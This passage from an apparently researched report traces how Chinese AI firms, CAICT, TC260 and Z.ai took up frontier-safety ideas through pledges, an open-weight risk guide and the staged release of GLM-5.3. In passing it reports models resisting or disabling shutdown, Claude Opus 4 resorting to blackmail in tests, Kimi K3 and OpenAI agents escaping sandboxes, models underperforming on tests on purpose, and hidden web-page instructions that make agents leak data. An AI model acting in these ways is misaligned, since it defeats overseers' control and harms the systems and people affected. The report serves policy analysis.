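CnAISDA cannot have shaped the December 2024 text as an organisation, because it launched two months later. CAICT is a member, so it could more easily have influenced the association by bringing its pledge into it.

### The July 2025 version

On 26 July 2025, at a session that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui presented the expanded text with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, the industry ministry's other research body in the association. Hinton, Bengio and Yao attended. An official from a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission gave one of the opening speeches.

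The preamble now names the members of CnAISDA as initiators of the pledge and CAICT as its leader. CAICT rewrote the research commitment and added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

The July version of the research commitment asks signatories to assess the risk of AI misuse in 前沿领域 ("frontier fields") and to prevent it in 高危场景 ("high-danger settings"). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads this as a possible nod to catastrophic misuse. The phrase could cover biological weapons, but it names no weapon and could equally cover fraud or attacks on power stations. The July text moved closer to Western concerns about misuse, but it dropped the December wording on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the only phrase that pointed towards loss of control.

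Under the new commitment on cooperation, companies should share their experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks, teach the public about AI, and help close the "intelligence divide" between those who have access to AI and those who don't. The sharing of experience resembles a Seoul promise on information sharing that was missing from the December pledges. The rest is closer to the Chinese government's international message about access and training, which CnAISDA had included in its founding text in Paris.

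Two of the intermediary institutions had their names on this version, so it is a fairer test of their influence than the first. It still contains no threshold and no promise to stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped launch the pledge in the same month that it published its own framework, but the pledge omits that framework's central idea of yellow and red lines. The laboratory may not have tried to include it, or companies may have been unwilling to accept it.

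It is also unclear whether companies signed the July version. Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. A reader commented on their article that this was misleading, because the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and because DeepSeek had just reported on how it carried out the first pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* states that five companies outside the original seventeen signed the updated text.

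CAICT's figures may reconcile these accounts. Its total of 22 signatories equals seventeen plus five, but it counts them as signatories of the AIIA Commitments, and the July 2025 disclosures covered the original six headings. CnAISDA's published text has no list of companies. The five newcomers probably joined the original pledge, and institutions probably announced the July version on the industry's behalf. If so, DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. CAICT said it would work with the signatory companies to put the new text into practice through disclosure and testing.

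### A separate pledge on AI agents

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments on the safety of AI agents, in another pledge led by the alliance. Concordia AI's newsletter mentions the pledge in one sentence and does not name the companies or describe what they promised.

Concordia AI reports that the alliance was working on agent safety before OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China early in the year. Agents had also appeared in the research clause of December 2024. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security had followed by March. The alliance has since collected good practice from cloud providers and tested the security of their services.

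The authorities warned about malicious plug-ins, agents that misunderstand what their users want, and hidden instructions on web pages that trick an agent into leaking data. Chinese users faced these problems directly, so officials and companies did not need a foreign scientist to point them out. The agent pledge probably draws less on Western examples than the 2024 Commitments do, although its text could change that judgement. CAICT's January 2026 report treats the July 2025 text as the latest version of the main pledge.

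### What CAICT thinks about loss of control

In a November 2025 report on AI safety, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Severe harms that current systems already cause get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but less serious. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets medium-to-low priority. CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

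Multiplying severity by likelihood is a normal way to rank risks, and many Western researchers would also say loss of control is some way off. But the method favours problems that have already appeared. By the time loss of control looked likely enough to move up the list, there might be little time left to write the tests. IDAIS participants asked for early-warning thresholds for this reason.

If CAICT held similar views a year earlier, its ranking would largely explain the AIIA Commitments, which give data security its own commitment but mention loss of control in only two words of a clause on research. A drafter with these priorities could sincerely adopt red-teaming and transparency from Seoul and see no need for a promise to stop.

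CAICT's January 2026 report cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid being shut down. It also mentions the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai, and recommends methods from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research for catching models that hide their abilities. But CAICT thinks world attention has moved from large-scale risks to practical ones, citing among other examples France's decision to call its 2025 meeting an "action" summit and Britain's renaming of its safety institute.

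The same report uses "red lines" in two different senses. CAICT writes that the alliance's safety benchmark, which covers content, data security and ethics, helps companies keep to the "red lines" of compliance (合规底线与红线). A few pages earlier, it uses the term for the limits on AI behaviour that IDAIS scientists want.

CAICT's position has some inconsistencies. Concordia AI was surprised that the November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, because Yu Xiaohui had stressed their importance in public. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which added a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This is the strongest sign so far that CAICT is paying more attention to these risks, and it could eventually give signatories of the AIIA Commitments something more specific to test for.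 The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when it would test for the rest.

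## Safety documents and practice at individual Chinese companies

Under collective pledges, each company decides what to test for and when to hold a model back, and few Chinese companies have published how they make those decisions. Z.ai (Zhipu AI) has gone furthest. In August 2026 it delayed the open release of a model on safety grounds, and in November it published a guide with Concordia AI on managing the risks of open-weight models. Neither step fulfils its promise in Seoul to publish its own safety framework.

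### What the Seoul signatories have published

Zhipu AI signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. The organisers expected signatories to share their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, so Zhipu AI had almost nine months to write one. MLex reported that the British government added MiniMax, which makes chatbots that play characters, and 01.AI, Kai-Fu Lee's open-source model company, to the list of signatories on the Friday before the summit opened on Monday. That left them only a weekend to write a framework before the summit. The timing suggests that they wanted to be on the list in time for Paris, but they could still have published a framework later.

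Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had complied. Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades nine leading AI companies, not including MiniMax and 01.AI. There is less evidence about those two, but there is no public sign that either has published a framework.

Among the Western signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published frameworks, but the Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Outsiders can see these changes by comparing the old and new versions, but they cannot track the Chinese signatories this way because those companies have not published comparable commitments.

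Zhipu AI published no threshold for frontier risks in the two years after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, whether or not the meeting changed Zhang Peng's mind about those risks.

### The guide for open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has eight named contributors. Five, including Brian Tse, are from Concordia AI, and three, Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang, are from Z.ai. Neither Zhang Peng nor Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, is among them. Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, whose research on tampering with open models they cite repeatedly, and the participants in two workshops that Concordia AI co-hosted in 2026, one in Paris and the other, with FAR.AI, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

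Despite its title, the document is a guide for developers in general and does not bind Z.ai. Tse and colleagues write that developers "should consider" various ways of releasing a model and invite others to build on their work, but they do not say that Z.ai will follow the advice. The guide reports no test scores, places no Z.ai model in a risk zone and names nobody at Z.ai who could stop a release. Z.ai could turn it into a safety framework by adding these things, but had not done so when the guide came out.

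The guide covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to or level with the best in the world, so most open models fall outside it. For those it does cover, a developer should consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** anyone can run the model in a hospital, a bank or a private project, under any country's rules, and the developer cannot see where.
- **Threat source:** potential attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer.
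- **Enabling capability:** the developer should consider what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after further training, however well the original behaves.
- **Societal resilience:** some societies can absorb more harm than others, for example because they have better cybersecurity or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three come from the Shanghai framework's analysis of environment, threat and capability, and the fourth is an addition. A model crosses a threshold when the danger from the first three is more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make this judgement as a whole, without testing each item separately.

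### Why the thresholds are lower

Tse and colleagues argue that a level of ability that is acceptable in a model kept on a company's own servers may be too dangerous if the same model's weights are published. A company that hosts its model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, so it can judge the model with those protections in place. A company that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Novices don't need the skill to do this themselves, because a more capable team can post an altered copy for anyone to download.

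Tse and colleagues' argument depends on how easily people can remove safeguards, and the research they cite supports it. A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training, sometimes even when the person doing it means no harm. Protection seems to last longer when developers filter dangerous material out of the original training data, because a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. This protection is still incomplete, since a user can supply the missing information later.

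The guide does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be, and some of its other advice favours less caution. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk compared with the best closed models. Models that exceed those need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models at the same level need standard tests, and weaker ones need only light measures. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to organisations that register. Attackers can't freely use those models, so a comparison with them could make an open release look less dangerous than it is. Comparing a release with what attackers can already get would be safer.

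Societal resilience is also hard to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country on the same day. A developer in Beijing could reasonably assess the resilience of China, the average country or the least prepared one, and might reach a different decision in each case.

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help. Tse and colleagues accept that such benefits reduce the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

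### Release, partial release or suspension

The guide keeps the Shanghai framework's green, yellow and red zones but ties them to the decision to publish weights:

| Zone | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full open release | The risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | Access for vetted researchers, approved users or customers of a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights |
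| Red | Suspension or postponement of release | The developer assesses the model again before deciding |

The yellow zone is the hardest to interpret. A staged release gives testers time to find problems and defenders time to repair software before attackers have the model. But if the last stage is full publication, attackers eventually get the same model. Tse and colleagues don't explain what has to change before a developer can move a yellow-zone model to full release. The strictest reading is that the model must first qualify as green, which few models with strong hacking abilities could do while safeguards remain so easy to remove.

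The guide's red zone, like the Shanghai framework's, is weaker than the Seoul Commitments because the guide's table only calls for the developer to suspend release. A developer that discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone cannot recall the model. In that case, Tse and colleagues look to the wider ecosystem, especially the websites that host models, but acknowledge that use restrictions often disappear when people upload altered copies.

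Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the guide because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission makes sense for a companion text, since the Shanghai framework already has red lines for loss of control. But a developer cannot shut down or correct copies of an open model that other people run, which seems relevant if the model starts to resist control. The lack of evidence in 2026 may also only mean that few people have looked. The omission matters more for Z.ai because the guide is the most detailed document on frontier risks that carries the company's name, and it does not address the danger behind several of the red lines that Zhang Peng signed.

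### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three months before the guide appeared. According to Axios, the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 78.0 percent. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these results.

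Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this hold with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public, so it could enforce the verified-user restriction only on its own service.

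Besides screening requests and monitoring the model's work, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. According to the guide, none of these safeguards would reliably survive publication of the model's weights. Anyone running the weights can switch off the screening and monitoring, and further training can weaken the refusals. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic, a competitor, weakened the model's safeguards after its release. Filtering the training data would have been more durable, but Z.ai wanted the model to be good at finding flaws, and the guide offers no way to limit that ability to defenders.

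The delay was therefore useful mainly for what people did during it. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If maintainers fixed many of them before the weights came out, the two weeks made some attacks harder. There are no public figures on how many they fixed, and two weeks is short for projects run by volunteers.

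One control continues after release. Under the licence, a company that sells access to the model as a service and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition applies to large cloud companies, which are unlikely to be the attackers, and it may also have a commercial purpose. Criminals can ignore the licence. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence.

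### Whether the guide shaped the release

The dates show that the guide recorded the release. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing a suitable release channel, and write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.ai's post of 14 August, the day it announced the delay. That post could only describe what the company intended to do, so the example is good evidence of Z.ai's plan but not of how thorough the tests were.

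Concordia AI could still have influenced the release before the guide was finished. It had published a Chinese report on responsible open-sourcing in April 2024, and it held a Shanghai workshop on open-weight models a few weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement. Joint work on the guide may have begun by then. But Tse and colleagues don't name the workshop participants, and neither organisation has said publicly that Concordia AI advised Z.ai on the model.

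Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that Tang Jie had recently defended open release in a staff memo, arguing that real security comes from broad participation and oversight. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 openly by then. But the company had other reasons to be careful. Between the two releases, its models became better at cyber tasks, and Chinese officials began to discuss limiting exports of advanced models. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had met AI companies about restrictions or licences, possibly including open-weight models. Trivium China, a policy research firm, named Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance as companies in the commerce ministry's reported talks.

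A company in such talks might want to show that it could manage risks without new rules. But officials were worried about Chinese technology being stolen or leaked, which is a different concern from hackers misusing it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that Beijing had not seen the open distribution of GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk, so there is little sign that officials ordered the delay. Z.ai could also copy or improve on Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and it presented GLM-5.3 as the more open alternative.

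Our best guess is that the guide mostly recorded and generalised what Z.ai had already done, and that Concordia AI's earlier work made the company somewhat more likely to explain the delay in terms of safety. The guide could have more effect on the next release. If Z.ai announces which zone that model falls in and why, it will be using the guide for more than describing past practice.

### Other companies

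Moonshot AI also published weights some time after a launch. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. Z.ai's two-week delay was not much longer, but it stands out because of its stated reason and the testing by outside partners. At the end of October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Moonshot may have been responding to Z.ai, to American practice or to Chinese officials, and no intermediary is on record as having advised it.

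DeepSeek's largest contribution has probably been its technical publications. Its paper on the R1 reasoning model was peer-reviewed and published in *Nature* in September 2025, and Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of good documentation. They also use R1 as a warning that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical when users can bypass a model's safeguards. The guide asks for the most important tests before release, but the *Nature* paper came out eight months after DeepSeek published the weights. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is relevant to controlling AI agents, but there is no public sign that Concordia AI or the Tsinghua institutes contributed to it.

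TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that the department has the same rank as Seed, the company's AI research team, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Despite its name, the department's known work is finding, cleaning, generating and checking training data. This could usefully include removing dangerous material, but the report does not mention any tests for frontier risks.

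Li Hang, who was ByteDance's head of research, signed the IDAIS red lines in 2024. The department is ByteDance's most visible safety measure since then, but no record connects it to him or to the dialogues. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments, but ByteDance did not.

Alibaba Cloud has a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate company-wide security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute also found that Alibaba Cloud was more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. There is no record of an intermediary helping with this work. For MiniMax, the best outside evidence is the fall in its risk scores on Concordia AI's monitoring platform, but the scores don't show whether the company changed anything because of the monitoring.

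### How outside graders rate them

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, which received the highest overall grade, is here for comparison:

| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
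| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from an overall D six months earlier to a failing grade. xAI of the United States and Mistral of France also failed, and Mistral finished below DeepSeek.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, with higher grades than Meta or xAI. This fits the emphasis on content in Chinese regulators' tests. Both companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. The Institute thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than company leadership, and criticised the companies for leaving extreme risks to government guidance.

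The grades depend partly on the priorities of the Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Two of its seven experts, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, have signed IDAIS statements. A panel of Chinese regulators would weight the six areas differently. For example, ChinAI reports that when CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1, they concentrated on whether sensitive content appeared in the model's reasoning, and found it in 6 percent of cases.

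Z.ai answered the Institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, so graders may have missed measures that those two companies keep private. However, the Institute's main complaint about all three was that they had no public safety framework, and outsiders could not use a private one to check a company's decisions.

The index closed ten weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it doesn't reflect the delay. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a separate evaluation in which the previous model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind the best American models on capability but far behind on safety. A similar test of both GLM-5.3's published weights and Z.ai's own service would show how much of the company's extra safety work remained effective after release.

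## Other routes by which the same ideas reached Chinese companies

Chinese companies could have encountered the same ideas without an intermediary. Foreign governments and researchers dealt with some of the companies directly, and the Chinese state published its own account of AI risks. The AI Industry Alliance had written pledges before, and in 2026 more capable models and misbehaving AI agents gave companies other reasons to be careful. Each of these explains part of what the companies promised and did.

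### Direct contact with foreigners

Foreign officials can ask a company to sign a text, and engineers can read Western safety frameworks online, without an introduction from a Beijing consultancy. The best evidence of direct contact by officials is Singer's report that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies themselves. The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories nine months later, so it was probably in touch with those companies too.

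There is more evidence that Chinese developers read Western laboratories' publications. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory cited Anthropic's policy. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the same hacking tests, so it probably also knew how Anthropic had released Mythos 5.

Foreign testers can also reach a Chinese company without its cooperation, because anyone can download an open-weight model. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard* (2026). By the end of October Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence. The British finding may have been one reason. Moonshot is not among the known signatories of the Seoul or AIIA Commitments, so neither required the change.

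Official talks are a weaker explanation. China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025 and discussed development and governance, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Such a meeting might influence a ministry but is unlikely to produce a company's testing procedure.

Direct contact doesn't explain why so few Chinese companies signed in Seoul. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could read the same documents as Zhipu AI, and the organisers would presumably have welcomed them. It also doesn't explain the AIIA Commitments well, because CAICT wrote them and only one of the seventeen signatories had already signed the Seoul text. The organisers' approaches may not have been fully direct either. They needed to know whom to ask, and they had invited Concordia AI to the summit, but there is no public record of how they found Zhipu AI.

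### How a state framework reaches a company

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework isn't binding, but it matters to companies because TC260 turns parts of it into technical standards, which regulators can then require companies to meet. Sheehan and Singer describe how quickly this can happen. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Compliance staff therefore have good reason to read the framework as a preview of future rules.

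The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw all three versions, but a different body led the work each time:

| Version | Lead drafters | Main additions on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | TC260, with advice from across the AI field | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; AI that becomes self-aware and escapes control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) | Misuse of open-source models; more detail on weapons knowledge; emergency shutdown; five grades of risk |
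| 3.0, September 2026 | The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre | Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown; AI that attacks computer systems on its own; recursive self-improvement |

Details of the first two versions come mainly from Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* and from Sheehan and Singer. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the third version's lead drafters.

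Observers disagree about how seriously TC260 took frontier risks in 2024. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that version 1.0 had "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it was "super high level" and very light on what Americans would call AI safety. They were probably comparing it with different documents, since version 1.0 named more severe risks than earlier Chinese documents had but was thin compared with the second version. Geopolitechs calls it a "declaration" of goals and principles, which fits both descriptions.

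TC260's February 2024 document on testing generative AI mentioned deception and self-replication before the IDAIS scientists agreed on red lines for both in Beijing that March. The Beijing red lines therefore can't have been its source, but TC260 could have taken these ideas from the first IDAIS meeting or from several well-known English papers, all of which came before the document.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

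Version 2.0 warned that extremists could use AI to gather knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. It warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but its only remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from a base model.

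The new grades differ from the thresholds in a Western safety framework. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the five levels run from low to extremely serious. An assessor considers where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. A modest model that handles drug orders for every hospital in a province might well get a higher grade than a far more capable one that helps a few programmers find software flaws. A developer applying the Seoul Commitments would worry first about the more capable model.

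The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much closer to the concerns of safety researchers. Its preface says that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might escape human foresight and control. The framework lists models that obtain system privileges without permission, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also says that people can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Two months later, Concordia AI and Z.ai based their guide on the same problem.

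An appendix deals with AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares its approach to personnel management. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and the operator should withdraw its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. A company could follow this advice without taking a view on superintelligence.

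The wording of version 3.0 also suggests that its drafters took the fifth principle from China's leadership. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that warns of extinction risk from AI, quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. The fifth principle, published eight weeks later, lists the same four elements in the same order, followed by the same aims of preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control. This match is closer than any between a TC260 framework and an IDAIS statement, although it doesn't show who advised Xi's speechwriters.

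### Are the intermediaries among the contributors?

The official notices of versions 2.0 and 3.0 name no intermediary. Apart from the lead bodies, they mention only professional institutions, research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs describes the first version as the product of wide consultation but does not name any of the intermediaries either.

The acknowledgements cover more people. Sheehan and Singer say that those in version 2.0 include the most influential technical organisations close to government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua would fit that description. OhmyNews counts 26 organisations that worked on version 3.0. One or two intermediaries could plausibly appear in such lists, but that would not show that they had supplied any particular clause.

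### The limits of the state explanation

TC260's framework is a poor explanation for the AIIA Commitments. Version 1.0, published three months earlier, warned about weapons, but the Commitments don't mention them. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from TC260's sponsor, and the two may have had little reason to coordinate. The Shanghai framework came out two months before version 2.0, so it could have drawn on version 1.0 for a list of risks, but not for yellow and red lines.

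State rules also covered far fewer risks than the state itself had listed. *AI Safety in China* observed that China's first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, covered only current harms. Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre acknowledged some of the gaps in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), saying that China still needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. A company that did only what regulators required would probably not have tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Z.ai therefore went beyond any known rule when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons.

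Foreign policy may explain some of the framework's language. Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because it came out at a Chinese cybersecurity event and led to Chinese standards. But on 15 September 2026, a day after version 3.0 appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman cited the framework when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

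### Earlier pledges and content rules

The AI Industry Alliance's pledges of 2019 and 2020 gave CAICT a ready-made form for the AIIA Commitments, a voluntary text that the alliance drafts and companies sign. CAICT had also done its own research, which in January 2026 it traced back to a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 AI safety framework. The promises on data security and on a named person in charge could easily have come from this earlier work.

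Content rules also made testing a regular practice for companies. The standards that the internet regulator published in March 2025 require developers to refresh their bank of test questions at least once a month. Companies had known since early 2024 that such standards were coming, so they would not have had to start from nothing to meet a promise to red-team models before release.

The order of the promises follows Seoul's opening paragraph, and neither source explains it. But the content rules may help explain why companies do so little beyond them. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks are "nowhere near the level" of American ones. He thinks Chinese companies already have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests, while American companies, with few legal duties, put more effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, the state's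 rules may have reduced companies' interest in the ideas the intermediaries were promoting.

### New models and the agent incidents of 2026

Companies and officials may also have changed their minds because of what AI systems did. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* attributes China's greater attention to AI risk to the rapid progress of frontier models. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos. According to Reuters, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger critical infrastructure.

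Incidents gave officials something more specific to respond to. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, so no expert had to persuade China's internet regulator that models could do this. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems outside. Version 3.0, which appeared two weeks later, describes models doing this to improve their test scores.

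China's response to AI agents started before that incident. In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the policy, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say. The rapid spread of OpenClaw in China a few months earlier is a likely cause of the policy. China has also begun to draft a compulsory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

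Company leaders have also been speaking more openly about safety. An article from Tsinghua CISS, Fu Ying's centre, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and stressed safety evaluation. Their companies are building more capable models, which is reason enough to raise the subject.

Events in 2026 cannot explain pledges from 2024 or a framework from July 2025. They are also more closely connected to expert work than they seem. In version 3.0, TC260 describes the break-in alongside two other examples, one of models disabling the script meant to shut them down and one of models deliberately doing badly on tests. The shutdown example closely resembles an experiment by Palisade Research that CAICT had described in January. TC260 could only have learned of behaviour like this because safety researchers had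 tested for it.

The same mixture appears in Chinese commentary. After China and the United States agreed to resume talks in May 2026, *AI Safety in China* summarised an essay by Chinese experts that cited the International AI Safety Report on the speed of progress and gave Mythos as an example. The report came from the expert network, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had contributed to it. Mythos made the essay's argument urgent, but the essay relied on the report to explain what Mythos meant.

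People can also draw opposite lessons from one event. Some of Sheehan's contacts told him that Chinese officials saw Mythos as just another cyber problem, which they had handled for years. Others told him that officials were shaken by it. Experts have the most room to influence policy when officials are undecided like this.

### Two sceptical views

In September 2025 Geopolitechs argued that Chinese AI policy had entered a calmer phase. Academics and well-known commentators still debated governance intensely, but the government had become more cautious, and many of these debates seemed to have little effect on policy. The regulator preferred to work through TC260's yearly updates rather than new binding laws. Geopolitechs also expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

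A second article, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, reports that Chinese industry people were still mostly concerned with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules, humanlike chatbots and copyright in training data. Some Chinese experts wondered why the United States, with no basic federal AI law, kept presenting itself as the leader on AI safety.

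Parts of this argument still hold. In version 3.0, TC260 names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation, and the matters Geopolitechs lists are the ones that cost companies money every month. The point about binding rules is weaker now. Since the first article, three departments have issued the policy on agents, and work has begun on a compulsory standard.

Geopolitechs also credits TC260 with gathering advice from across the AI community, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that experts have little influence. That argument is more convincing as a claim about public debate. Outsiders usually see a professor's conference speech, which may change nothing, but not the same professor's comments on a draft, which may change a clause.

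China Media Project makes a different objection, that Chinese and Western texts use the same words for different aims. Alex Colville supports this with tests of approved chatbots. In one, he asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Colville points out that Zhipu AI regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model also told him there was no such thing as a "democratization process" in Taiwan.

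His tests show that the companies enforce political controls on their models, so a Western reader should not assume "safe" means harmless. The companies may also have other concerns. A developer can censor answers about Xinjiang and also try to stop its model from writing malware, and since August 2026 Z.ai has claimed to screen for both, or something close to it.

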